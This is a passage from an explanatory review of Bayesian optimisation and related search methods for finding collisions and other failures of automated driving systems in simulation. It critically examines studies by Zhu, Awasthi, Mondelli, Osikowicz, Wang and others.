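A pass/fail score gives the acquisition function very little information. Suppose a collision scores 1, everything else scores 0, and none of the seed runs ends in a collision. If m is also 0, every entry in r is zero and the model predicts a score of 0 everywhere. Candidates then differ only in their uncertainty, so the program keeps choosing scenarios far from those it has already run, which in effect spreads its tests evenly.

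Zhu and colleagues faced this problem when they tested a controller that steers and brakes among other vehicles. Their method resembles Bayesian optimisation but uses a simpler surrogate model than a Gaussian process and looks for the lowest score instead of the highest. In runs without a collision, the score is the sum of the distances between the ego vehicle and every other vehicle over all time steps, so the search moves towards scenarios where other vehicles stay close to the ego vehicle. In runs with a collision, the score uses the smallest distances to the vehicles that were hit and a fixed value for each of the others. Without the fixed value, the search could favour scenarios where other vehicles drive alongside at a safe distance.

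If the score for the cut-in is minus the lowest time to collision, every collision scores 0, so once the search has found one crash, no other scenario can beat it. A tester could instead score each collision by its closing speed at impact, in m/s. The cut-in would then score −3.5 at a gap of 40 m, −1.5 at 20 m, 0 at 13.3 m and 6.3 at 10 m. The score would keep rising as the crashes got worse, with no jump at the gap where collisions begin.

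When a score covers several kinds of danger, testers must also choose how to combine them. In *Automatic Generation Method of Autonomous Driving Simulation Test Scenarios*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) added the rate of collisions, the rate of running red lights and the average distance driven off the road, with equal weights. With this sum, a scenario in which the car runs many red lights can outrank one in which it hits a pedestrian. They also tried a search that kept the three measures separate. Zhu and colleagues likewise list designing the score as a difficulty of their approach, because it often combines several criteria and is hard to settle in advance.

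Even a carefully designed score can jump when the driving system switches from one manoeuvre to another. Zhu and colleagues tested a controller that changes lanes only if the other vehicles are beyond a safety distance, which they set at 10 m lengthwise, and otherwise brakes or accelerates. Moving a vehicle in the next lane from 9.9 to 10.1 m away can therefore change the manoeuvre. In some of the collisions they found, the ego vehicle changed lanes to avoid one vehicle and then could not brake in time for a slower one ahead.

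A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel models such a jump poorly. With a prior standard deviation of 3 and a length scale of 10 m, it predicts that scores 1 m apart will typically differ by about 0.3. If one run ends safely at −2.5 and its neighbour ends in a crash at 5, the program can fit both scores only by making the length scale much shorter. But then each run gives almost no information about scenarios more than a metre or two away, even in regions where the score changes smoothly. If the length scale stays long, the model smooths out the jump and misplaces the edge of the failure region. Testers can instead use a rougher kernel, such as the Matérn kernel, or a model based on decision trees, which can represent sudden steps.

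**Noise.** Some simulators give different scores for the same scenario, for example because pedestrians move at random. The standard remedy is to add the noise variance to the diagonal of K, so that the model's predictions no longer have to match each result exactly. In the one-run example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would change the prediction at 20 m from −1.5 to −1.7 and raise its standard deviation from 0 to 0.45, so repeating that run would be informative.

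Noise also complicates expected improvement, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. Frazier says that programs often replace that score with the highest predicted mean among the scenarios already tested. Another rule, the knowledge gradient, measures how much a run would raise the highest predicted mean across all scenarios, tested or not, and can do substantially better than expected improvement when the noise is strong. Most work assumes that the noise is equally strong in every scenario, which is doubtful for driving. Near the edge of a failure region, a small random difference can decide whether the cars collide, but farther away it may hardly affect the score.

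### Why many parameters weaken the method

With more parameters, two scenarios are likely to lie further apart, so simulating one gives less information about the other. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and has a length scale of 0.5. At the typical distance between two random scenarios, the correlation is 0.51 with two parameters, 0.14 with six and only 0.001 with twenty. With twenty parameters, the model would then predict roughly the same score and the same uncertainty for almost every untested scenario, so the acquisition function would give them nearly equal values.

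Fitting the model also becomes harder. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that a program can get stuck if it starts with length scales that are too short. All the correlations are then so close to zero that small changes to the length scales don't measurably change the likelihood, so the program can't determine which way to adjust them.

*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that most remedies assume some structure in the score or restrict the search. A trust region restricts the search to a box around the best scenario so far. The program typically enlarges the box after a series of improvements and shrinks it after a series of runs without any. The restriction makes the score easier to model, but the search may use up its runs around one failure and miss failures elsewhere.

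A low-dimensional embedding replaces the full set of parameters with a few directions, often random ones, each of which changes many parameters at once. It works well if the score depends on only a few combinations of parameters. The search can't reach a failure that requires a combination these directions can't produce. Other methods try to identify the few parameters that matter, or treat the score as a sum of parts that each depend on a few parameters.

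Qin and colleagues used a tree-structured Parzen estimator to vary seven weather and traffic parameters. The program divides past runs into the most critical 15% and the rest, rather than predicting each scenario's score. For each parameter, it estimates how often each value occurs in the critical group, l(x), and in the other group, g(x). It then draws candidate values from l and picks the one with the highest ratio l/g, which under this model also has the highest expected improvement.

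Suppose a tester has run 100 cut-ins. The gap was under 10 m in 9 of the 15 most critical runs but only 5 of the other 85. The ratio of these two shares is (9/15)/(5/85) = 10.2, so the program would favour short gaps. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, 56% of the scenarios chosen this way were critical, compared with 18% for random search.

The program chooses each parameter's value separately, which lets it handle many parameters but can also make it miss combinations. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, collisions at larger starting distances needed a slower vehicle ahead or a later lane change. Each value might be almost as common in safe runs as in collisions, which would give ratios near 1 even if the combination were dangerous. This is a serious weakness if corner cases are combinations of values that are each normal.

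Recent work suggests that a simpler remedy can be enough, which is to increase the length scales with the square root of the number of parameters. This keeps the correlation at the typical distance the same. In the example above, a length scale of 1.58 for twenty parameters would restore the correlation of 0.51. Doumont and colleagues compared methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters, including simulated walking robots and the design of a car for low weight. Adding trust regions to an ordinary Gaussian process with a prior that favours these longer length scales did not help on any of the problems where they tried it. On a set of artificial test functions, however, the ranking of methods changed from one function to the next.

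These results weaken the old advice to stay below 20 parameters, but none of the six problems was a driving test. Longer length scales assume that the score changes gradually, and an isolated corner case violates that assumption. One example is the system that loses track of the other car only at gaps between 31 and 34 m. With a length scale of 1.58 times the full range, the model assumes a correlation of 0.999 between the scores of two cut-ins that differ only by 3 m in the gap. After a safe run at 30 m, it would predict with near certainty that the same cut-in at 33 m is also safe. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proposes an even smoother model, a modified linear one, which would be even less able to represent such a narrow range of failures.

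### Searching for the boundary instead of the maximum

A tester may learn more from the boundary between scenarios that end safely and those that end in failure than from the scenario with the highest score, because the boundary shows the limits of what the system can handle. In the cut-in, a search for the highest score moves towards the shortest gap, the greatest speed difference and the slipperiest road, where no driver could avoid a crash.

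Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, argue that corner cases lie along the performance boundary, where a small change can turn a safe scenario into a collision. They simulated a car approaching the end of a traffic jam in a bend and varied its speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam and the width of the radar's field of view. They fitted a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts the probability of a collision instead of a score. In two runs on opposite sides of the boundary, the approaching car drove at about 47 km/h and the last vehicle in the jam at about 15.5 km/h. They collided when the radar's field of view was 11.4 degrees wide but not when it was 13.3 degrees wide.

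Batsch and colleagues chose all their runs in advance. A search can instead use an acquisition function that concentrates the runs near the boundary. One such rule is the straddle, which Bryan and colleagues introduced in 2005:

a(x) = 1.96 × σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|.

Here θ is the score at which failure begins. The value is high for scenarios whose predicted score is uncertain and close to θ. Suppose θ is 1.5 and a third candidate, C, has a predicted score of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

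| Candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement over 2.1 | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.40 | −1.02 |

A search for the maximum would run C, which will probably give the worst outcome yet. The straddle ranks C last because C is almost certainly a failure, so running it would reveal little about where failures begin. It ranks B first because B could fall on either side of the failure threshold.

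According to Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, the straddle runs too many scenarios at the edges of the parameter ranges, where uncertainty tends to be high because there are no runs beyond the edge. They recommend rules that calculate how much a run would improve the predictions over the whole space, and they derived versions for pass/fail outcomes. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) keeps the straddle but replaces the fixed 1.96 with a random weight in each round, which varies how much the search explores. A rule in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) picks the run that should most enlarge the set of conditions the tester can declare safe.

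Boundary searches also have to handle jumps in the score. Betti and colleagues compared the straddle with methods that only classify each run as above or below the threshold. One of their simulations modelled a ball rolling between two hollows, with three parameters and an output that jumped depending on where the ball came to rest. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds the whole region above the threshold without false alarms. The straddle did well at first but did not reach an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 runs, whereas the classification methods reached high scores more efficiently. In a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, the methods that predicted the output did not reach 0.95 in any repetition.

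Classification discards the difference between a near miss and a harmless run, so predicting the score is more efficient when the score changes smoothly. The better approach for a driving test therefore depends on how often the system switches manoeuvres within the logical scenario. Betti and colleagues also note that their method refines a boundary that the first runs have already located, and that there is no clear reason it would discover a separate one. A boundary search may trace the edge of one failure region precisely and still miss an isolated region that none of the first runs landed in.

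## What has Bayesian optimisation found in driving tests?

In published driving tests, Bayesian optimisation has found collisions, near misses, cars leaving the road and a motion planner failing to produce a plan. Most of the studies also report that it saved many runs. The apparent saving depends on the comparison, which was running every point of a grid in some studies and random sampling in others. A few studies made no comparison.

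### Early tests, 2019 to 2024

*Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues, 2019) simulated a low-speed automated vehicle approaching a pedestrian hidden behind parked cars. The search varied the vehicle's speed (40 to 60 km/h), its braking (3 to 6 m/s²), the pedestrian's speed (5 to 20 km/h) and the angle at which the pedestrian crossed. The score measured how far the vehicle intruded into a 5 m safety zone and was worst in a collision. The search found one collision in which the vehicle drove at 58 km/h and braked at 3 m/s² while the pedestrian ran at almost 18 km/h. In another, the vehicle drove at only 42 km/h and braked at 4 m/s².

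Gangopadhyay and colleagues' search found no violations with braking above 5 m/s², and they concluded that braking harder than this would be a safe strategy. The search is not enough to support that conclusion. The vehicle's radar had a range of 15 m, but a car braking at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 28 m to stop. After 15 m it would still be travelling at about 41 km/h, so whether it hit the pedestrian would depend on timing, and the search may not have tried the timings that lead to a collision.

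Gangopadhyay and colleagues also wanted to find more than one failure in each search. After their program finds a failure, it finds the points on either side of it along each parameter where the score returns to zero. It then excludes the box between those points and searches the rest of the space. On a mathematical function with ten variables, this method found all 512 minima. In the driving test it found several different collisions, but it was not compared with another method, so it is unclear whether random sampling would have found them as quickly.

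Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios*, simulated an ego vehicle turning right at one urban intersection and left at another. A pedestrian crossed its path, with a truck and a second car nearby. The search varied how long the pedestrian waited, where the ego vehicle started and how fast the second car could go. They repeated the search with five scores, including the straight-line distance to the pedestrian and post-encroachment time. Right-turn scenarios were critical when the ego vehicle arrived just behind the truck and could not see the pedestrian. The five scores led to similar groups of critical scenarios, although some scores were more sensitive than others.

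Each of the two main experiments took about 430 runs. Running the full grid of 625,000 points would have taken more than 217 days at 30 seconds per run. But the ego vehicle's 250 starting positions were only 0.2 m apart, and 1 m steps would have cut the grid to a fifth of its size. The second car's speed had no visible effect at the right turn, and leaving it out would have cut the grid to 12,500 points. Schütt and colleagues ran neither the grid nor a random sample, so nobody knows which critical scenarios the 430 runs missed.

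At Tongji University, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared search methods directly in *Automatic Testing Method Based on Optimization Algorithms*. They ran planning software on its own computer, connected to a driving simulator. The scenario was a slow cut-in with six varied parameters: the speeds of the two other cars, their initial distances from the ego vehicle, and the trigger distance and length of the lane change. The score was minus the lowest time to collision.

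The study compared Bayesian optimisation with random search and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm kept a population of ten scenarios and produced each new generation by combining and slightly changing the most critical ones. Each method had 400 runs, and the table gives averages over four repetitions.

| Result | Genetic algorithm | Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
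| Runs with a lowest time to collision under 3 s, relative to random search | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Runs with a lowest time to collision of 0.2 to 1 s | 43.25 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Number of runs until the first of these | 24.5 | 95.25 | 197 |
| Collisions (0.2 s or less) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The paper's abstract reports a higher ratio for Bayesian optimisation, but the detailed results favour the genetic algorithm throughout. Part of the genetic algorithm's lead came from repetition, because the count includes every repeat of the same near miss. When Xing and colleagues plotted the 37 most critical runs of each method, many of the genetic algorithm's points coincided exactly, while those from Bayesian optimisation were about 31 times as spread out. But repetition can't explain why the genetic algorithm also reached its first near miss much sooner.

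The test bench may have put Bayesian optimisation at a disadvantage. Messages between the two computers sometimes arrived late or got lost, and the planner's computing time varied, so the same scenario could give different scores. Neither method settled on a single worst case. The collision counts, six against three in 1,600 runs each, are also too small to rank the two methods.

Huang, Sun and Tian (2024) used Bayesian optimisation to search for worst cases in *A Bayesian Optimization Method for Finding the Worst-Case Scenarios of Autonomous Vehicles*. Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* that Bayesian optimisation struggles when scenarios have many parameters. They group it with search methods that use simplified models of human drivers.

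### A motion planner with two ways to fail

Awasthi and colleagues ran a complete grid of tests, then checked how quickly Bayesian optimisation found the failures in it. They tested a motion planner on a two-lane motorway with a slower vehicle ahead. The planner repeatedly calculates a short trajectory that satisfies a set of constraints, and chooses between overtaking, following and stopping. One constraint keeps it far enough from the other vehicle that no run ended in a collision.

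The car could still fail in two ways. In some runs, it swerved too far while overtaking and left the road, which Awasthi and colleagues defined as moving more than 3.5 m sideways. In others, the planner found no valid trajectory from the starting conditions, so the car never moved.

The first experiment varied the speed of the ego vehicle (5 to 25 m/s), the speed of the vehicle ahead (0 to 20 m/s) and the initial distance between them (50 to 100 m). With eleven values for each, the grid had 1,331 points. A clustering program grouped the results and found 56 runs that left the road, 52 in which the planner had no solution and 1,223 without a failure.

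Awasthi and colleagues then tried four versions of the search, each combining one of two acquisition functions with one of two scores. One score was the largest sideways displacement, and the other was only whether the planner had found a solution. They tried each version ten times, with 15 seed runs and a limit of 150 runs in total.

| Acquisition function | Score | Attempts that found both kinds of failure |
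|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Sideways displacement | 10 of 10 |
| Thompson sampling | Planner found a solution or not | 10 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | Sideways displacement | 5 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | Planner found a solution or not | 8 of 10 |

When the search used the displacement score and probability of improvement, the greedier of the two rules, it found a scenario in which the car left the road and then kept testing similar ones. With Thompson sampling, it kept returning to other parts of the space. Luck could explain the difference between ten successes and eight, but is unlikely to explain that between ten and five.

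The displacement score also missed one kind of failure. When the planner had no solution, the car stayed at its starting position, 1.75 m from the reference line, and the resulting score of 1.75 m looks like a perfectly safe run. A search that uses this score is not guided towards such failures and can find them only by exploring.

The yes-or-no score had the opposite effect. As usual with such a score, the program spread its runs over the whole space until it found its first planner failure. This is slow if failures are rare, but here it gave even the greedy rule a better chance of finding both kinds of failure.

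The second experiment added the car's position in its lane, wind gusts of up to 25 m/s and road friction from 0.2 (ice) to 0.8 (dry asphalt). The planner's internal model did not include wind or friction. The grid now had 19,800 points, and the car left the road in 6,174 of them, or 31%. The planner had no solution in another 720.

With 30 seed runs, Thompson sampling and the displacement score, the search very quickly found cases where the car left the road. It was much less reliable at finding planner failures, and one of the ten attempts needed 472 runs. When Awasthi and colleagues alternated between the two scores from one run to the next, the search needed fewer runs on average to find a planner failure, and the number varied less between attempts. This remedy takes little effort, but the tester has to know in advance that the planner can fail in this way and have a score that detects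 it.

### What random draws would have found

Awasthi and colleagues report that in the first experiment the mean and median number of runs needed to find each kind of failure were below 100, including seed runs. They leave out the means for the greedy versions, which sometimes failed. The grid took 1,331 runs, at least 13 times as many, and for six parameters they claim a reduction of two orders of magnitude. They did not compare the search with random sampling. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, uses their cluster sizes to work out how random sampling would have done.

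Suppose a tester picks points from the first grid at random. The chance of a planner failure is p₁ = 52/1,331, and the chance of leaving the road is p₂ = 56/1,331. The average number of draws until both have turned up is

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) = 25.6 + 23.8 − 12.3 ≈ 37.

The first two terms are the average waits for each kind of failure. The third is the average wait for whichever comes first, and we subtract it because the tester waits for both at the same time.

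Random draws would thus have found both kinds of failure after about 37 runs. "Below 100" could mean 30 or 90, so the reported figures do not show that the search was faster than chance. The greedy rule did clearly worse than chance. It missed one kind of failure in five and two of its ten attempts, whereas 150 random draws would miss one about 0.4% of the time.

The same calculation for the six-parameter grid gives 28 runs, fewer than the 30 seed runs the search made before it started using its model to choose runs. Counting only planner failures, random sampling would take 27.5 draws on average to find one, while the slowest search took 472 runs.

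This calculation somewhat overstates how well random sampling performs, because a grid places many of its points at the limits of the parameter ranges, where the most dangerous combinations tend to be. At least one parameter is at its minimum or maximum in 45% of the points in the first grid and 97% in the second. Failures may make up a smaller share of the space when a search can choose any value within the ranges. If the share were half as large in the first experiment, random sampling would need about 74 runs on average. It would miss one kind of failure within 150 runs about 9% of the time, which is still less often than the greedy searches did. The correction could be much larger for the second experiment, because its grid had only five values for each speed.

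A full grid is a weak baseline because it is meant to map the whole space, so its number of runs is fixed in advance, no matter how early the first failure appears. A tester who wanted only one example of each failure could run the grid points in random order and stop after about 37 runs.

The size of the grid is also arbitrary. Halving the step size in the first experiment would give 21 values per parameter and 9,261 points. The same search would then seem seven times as efficient, but random draws would still need roughly 37 runs.

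Adding parameters has a similar effect. The second grid was 15 times as large as the first, but planner failures were almost as common in it (3.6% compared with 3.9%). This would make sense if the failures depended mainly on the two speeds and the distance, because adding a parameter that doesn't affect a failure makes the grid larger without making the failure rarer. The search's good results with six parameters are therefore weak evidence of how well it would find a failure that needs six particular values at once.

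Some of the failures in the second experiment were also close to unavoidable. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car needs about 159 m to stop from 25 m/s, and the largest initial distance was 100 m. If the vehicle ahead was stationary, braking alone could not have stopped the car in time.

These results don't show that Bayesian optimisation is no better than chance, because common failures leave it little to improve on. If random sampling takes 37 runs and the first 15 runs of a search are seed runs, even a perfect search could save only about 20. A failure that occupies one ten-thousandth of the space would take 10,000 random runs to find on average, but a search could reach it in far fewer if the score rose gradually towards it. Testers looking for corner cases care about rare failures of this kind, and neither of Awasthi and colleagues' experiments included one.

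### Tests against random sampling

Mondelli and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with a form of random sampling, giving each the same number of runs. They tested a motion planner whose task was to move into the right-hand lane of a motorway with one other car nearby. ProSim controlled the other car. This traffic simulator was trained on recorded driving and can steer a simulated car realistically towards a given goal.

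The search varied only the two coordinates of the position that the other driver was trying to reach, and ProSim generated the steering, braking and reactions along the way. The criticality score was the negative of the smallest distance between the cars. The search used a Gaussian process and the upper confidence bound, with no seed runs.

For comparison, Mondelli and colleagues used Sobol sampling, which spreads points more evenly than ordinary random sampling. They gave each method 75 runs for each of the other car's three starting positions.

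| Other car's starting position | Collisions, Bayesian optimisation | Collisions, Sobol sampling | Mean smallest distance, Bayesian optimisation | Mean smallest distance, Sobol sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 16% | 0% | 1.91 m | 2.72 m |
| Ahead and to the right | 35% | 12% | 1.84 m | 3.01 m |
| Behind | 21% | 3% | 1.98 m | 4.22 m |

The search produced 54 collisions in 225 runs, compared with 11 for Sobol sampling. The collisions pointed to weaknesses in the planner, which assumed that other cars would keep to their lane at constant speed and so left too little room when the car ahead braked. The planner also did not account for cars behind the ego vehicle. When the other car started there, it sometimes overtook and merged into the right-hand lane ahead of the ego vehicle, and the two collided.

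The first row is the strongest evidence for the search, because the search found 12 collisions where 75 evenly spread runs found none. In the other two rows, Sobol sampling also found collisions, so either method would have been enough for a tester who needed only one example. The search is designed to return to places where it has already found trouble, so its collision rate should be higher once it has found a first crash. The rate does not show how soon the search found that crash or how many separate failure modes it uncovered.

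In the runs that Mondelli and colleagues made, the other car's trajectories differed from run to run about as much as under Sobol sampling, so the runs were at least not near-copies of one another. But the comparison covers only one search per starting position, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the search. It is also little evidence about harder spaces, because the search had only two coordinates and 75 points cover a two-dimensional space quite well.

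The most thorough comparison uses scenarios with far more parameters. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) tests a small neural network that drives in the simulator MetaDrive. Each scenario is described by 461 numbers and consists of a road built from five blocks, such as curves and roundabouts, and up to 40 other vehicles.

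A perfect drive scores 1, and worse drives score closer to 0. The score is the share of the route completed times the share of time spent in the correct lane, multiplied by 0.60 for every collision with a vehicle and by 0.65 for every collision with a sidewalk. A car that completes 80% of the route, stays in the correct lane 90% of the time and hits one vehicle scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.60 ≈ 0.43.

Osikowicz and colleagues first simulated 100,000 scenarios to find the one with the lowest score. They could then measure how close each search came to the true worst case, which is impossible when testing a new system. Each search had a budget equal to 100 runs at 60 frames per second, and they repeated each method 50 times.

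Their own method saves computing time by running some simulations at a lower frame rate. A run at 10 frames per second takes a sixth as much computing time as one at 60. The program first picks the most promising scenario, then uses its model to predict how much a lower frame rate would change the score. It chooses the lowest rate for which the predicted change is small enough, but about one run in ten uses the full rate regardless. In 92.5% of a sample of 1,000 scenarios, the frame rate made little difference to the score.

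Averaged over the whole budget, the method's distance from the worst case was 37% smaller than that of random search and 17% smaller than that of ordinary Bayesian optimisation at the full frame rate. Its lead over ordinary Bayesian optimisation came early and had disappeared by the end. It was still ahead of random search at that point, with about a 69% chance of being closer to the worst case, compared with 50% if the two were equally good.

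This advantage is real but modest compared with savings of a hundredfold or more over a grid. One reason is that random search does fairly well when many scenarios are nearly as bad as the worst. For example, a hundred random draws from 100,000 scenarios have a 63% chance of including at least one of the worst 1,000.

The random search also had to use the full frame rate. At 10 frames per second, the same budget would have allowed 600 draws, which would almost certainly have included one of the worst 1,000. A tester would have had to confirm the result at the full rate, because the low rate misjudges some scenarios. Nobody ran this low-rate random search, so part of the 37% may come from using low-rate simulations. The model's guidance seems to have helped too, since ordinary Bayesian optimisation also had to use the full frame rate and still did better than random search.

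Osikowicz and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in their searches instead of a Gaussian process. They chose it after comparing several models on 4,000 results from 1,000 scenarios, each simulated at four frame rates. The random forest explained 83% of the variation in scores, while the Gaussian process predicted scores far less accurately than guessing the average would have.

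Every model ran at its default settings, which particularly handicaps a Gaussian process because its length scales have to suit the number of parameters. The 83% may also be too high. If the random split put one frame rate of a scenario in the training data and another in the test data, the forest was in effect tested on a scenario it had been trained on. The searches don't depend on that figure, and they show that Bayesian optimisation can beat random sampling even with 461 numbers per scenario, given a suitable model.

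### One hundred simulated pedestrians

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimisation to find near misses, then used them to improve the car. In the simulation, the car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian waited to cross. The pedestrian's behaviour came from COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive traffic, decide and move. It can represent individuals who differ in caution or walking speed, for example, and the same individual can behave differently from one run to the next.

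Wang and colleagues created 100 individual pedestrians and ran a separate search for each. Each search varied only how far away the car was when the pedestrian appeared, from 6 to 18 seconds of driving. It looked for the shortest post-encroachment time in 60 runs, the first 15 of them random. For eight pedestrians, it found a time below 1.5 s, the threshold for a critical encounter. The shortest was 1.05 s. Most of these encounters occurred when the car was 6 to 10 seconds away, but only some of the runs in that range were critical.

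The experiment does not show that Bayesian optimisation reduced the number of runs needed. Sixty runs are enough to test a 12-second range at 0.2-second intervals, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple grid would also have been feasible. They chose Bayesian optimisation because it can handle noisy results and would still work with more parameters. Because of the noise, a pedestrian whose lowest value was 1.6 s may be no safer than one whose lowest was 1.4 s.

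In the second half of the study, Wang and colleagues tested whether the critical cases were useful, which is unusual. The controller they tested comes with the CARLA simulator and starts an emergency stop when the pedestrian is within a set distance. They tuned that distance three times, using a second Bayesian optimisation to minimise delay while keeping encounters safe and braking gentle. The first tuning used the eight critical cases, the second used eight randomly chosen pedestrians and timings, and the third used eight encounters with a much more erratic simulated jaywalker. They then tested each tuned controller on the most critical encounter found for each of the 100 pedestrians.

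| Controller | Shortest post-encroachment time | Encounters with sudden braking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on the eight critical cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on eight random cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on random cases made the average encounter safer and smoother but left some encounters below the 1.5 s threshold. Tuning on the critical cases brought every encounter above the threshold with almost no extra delay. The jaywalker's erratic behaviour led to a controller that braked too early, which also kept every encounter above the threshold but caused five times as much delay as tuning on the critical cases.

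However, the comparison favours the critical cases because the 100 test encounters included the eight used for that tuning, which had been the most dangerous of the 100 beforehand. A fairer test would use new pedestrians. The car was also very simple and did not actively yield to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues ran the search on the simulator's own controller because it was easier to run in large batches than Autoware, the full driving system they used in another part of the study.

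## Are the failures it finds varied and realistic?

A list of simulated crashes helps engineers only if the crashes have different causes and the system could have prevented them. Critics of search-based testing doubt that the crashes it finds meet either condition, and add that a search can vary only the parameters someone has specified. These objections apply to every search method, and much of the work addressing them has used methods other than Bayesian optimisation.

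### Many copies of one failure

A search for the highest score can keep finding the same failure, as one greedy version did in the motion planner tests by Awasthi and colleagues. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported the same problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to make the system fail, and simulated two cars approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. In most of the failures found, the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

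To address this, Corso, Du and colleagues added a bonus for failures unlike those already found. To measure how much two paths differ, the program cuts each into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres. Two paths that run 3 m apart throughout therefore have a dissimilarity of 3 m. They report that their changes to the reward led to a larger and more varied set of failures.

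In Bayesian optimisation, the same idea takes the form of a penalty in the acquisition function. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) cites earlier work that used such a penalty to find varied prompts that make a language model misbehave. A simple version takes a candidate's expected improvement and subtracts its correlation with the nearest known failure, multiplied by a weight. Suppose one candidate has an expected improvement of 1.4 and a correlation of 0.9, while another has 0.8 and 0.1. With a weight of 1, their values become 0.5 and 0.7, so the program runs the second. With any weight below 0.75, it would run the first.

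Such a penalty compares the parameters of scenarios, not the causes of their failures. In the cut-in example, it might move the search from a 10 m gap to a 4 m gap at a different speed, which looks like a new scenario even though the car still fails because it brakes too late.

Clustering groups similar failures after the search. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) describes each crash as a sequence of events, such as the other car cutting in, braking in the same lane and getting hit. The distance between two crashes is the number of events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. A program links each crash to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with many internal links and few external ones. For each of two driving systems, this grouped roughly 200 crashes into about 12 failure modes.

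By contrast, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, report about 404 distinct clusters per run. They used language models to plan how other vehicles move around the ego vehicle, and measured diversity from the planned positions and speeds instead of the events before the crash. On their scale from 0 (identical plans) to 1 (nothing in common), their average was 0.547, the highest of the methods they compared. Two plans at that distance still share about 62% of their entries. A count of failure modes means little unless the reader knows how the researchers decided that two failures were the same.

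The search also has to find the separate failures before anyone can cluster them. Martin and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises digits, using ten digits in ten colours. They removed ten of the 100 combinations from its training data, either every colour of one digit, every digit in one colour, or ten random pairs. A language model chose which combination to test next, and in some experiments Gaussian processes overrode its choice in 10% of the steps.

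The search did much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the gaps were scattered. This is probably partly because the design uses separate Gaussian processes for digits and colours. One of them can learn that the digit 7 fails. But if the failures are random pairs, a typical digit fails in only one of its ten colours, so the digit alone predicts almost nothing. Corner cases that combine individually normal values are hard to find for the same reason. Martin and colleagues also warn that their override exploits patterns well but can miss disjoint failures, which lie apart from the rest.

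If a surrogate model wrongly predicts that a region is safe, the search will rarely go there and the mistake will remain. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mixes random tests into the search and combines several surrogate models to try to prevent this. The paper tests programs that play two multi-agent games and a program that controls a two-legged walking robot, but no driving system.

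The surrogate is a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from a starting situation. For a set share of the tests, the program draws a situation at random and runs it whatever the prediction. For the rest, it keeps drawing until it finds a situation with a predicted chance of failure above 50%. The table shows how well the model predicted failures in separate test data after 150,000 tests. Recall is the share of all failures that the model predicted, and precision is the share of its predicted failures that were real.

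| Result | Predator and prey game | Navigation game | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before the tests | 56% | 37% | 41% |
| Recall with no random tests | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Recall with 20% random tests | 24% | 51% | 27% |
| Recall with 50% random tests | 42% | 67% | 45% |
| Precision with no random tests | 35% | 77% | 30% |
| Precision with 50% random tests | 15% | 47% | 23% |

Without random tests, the walking robot's model recognised only a tenth as many failures by the end as it had at the start. The search had supplied it mainly with failures it could already predict. This drop did not occur in the navigation game, but random tests improved recall there too. They also lower precision, so more of the tests end without a failure.

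Retraining a whole network takes many tests. When tests are scarce, the method instead uses a weighted average of three networks and mainly adjusts how much each network counts. After 10,000 tests, the mixture had an average precision (a summary of precision and recall, where 1 is best) of 0.54 in the navigation game, compared with 0.21 for a single retrained network. For the walking robot, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.22 and 0.21.

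The task in this comparison was fairly easy because one of the three networks had learned from the agent under test, so the mixture mostly had to give that network a high weight. Someone testing a new driving system has no such network, although one trained on an earlier software version might come close. Better recall suggests that a search will miss fewer failures, but Yang, Xu and colleagues did not count how many different kinds of failure the search found.

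### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Zhang and colleagues found that most studies they reviewed did not consider whether the system could have avoided the failure. A car that has stopped at a crossing, for example, can't avoid a pedestrian who walks into it. One study treated every collision as critical, including some for which the pedestrian was responsible.

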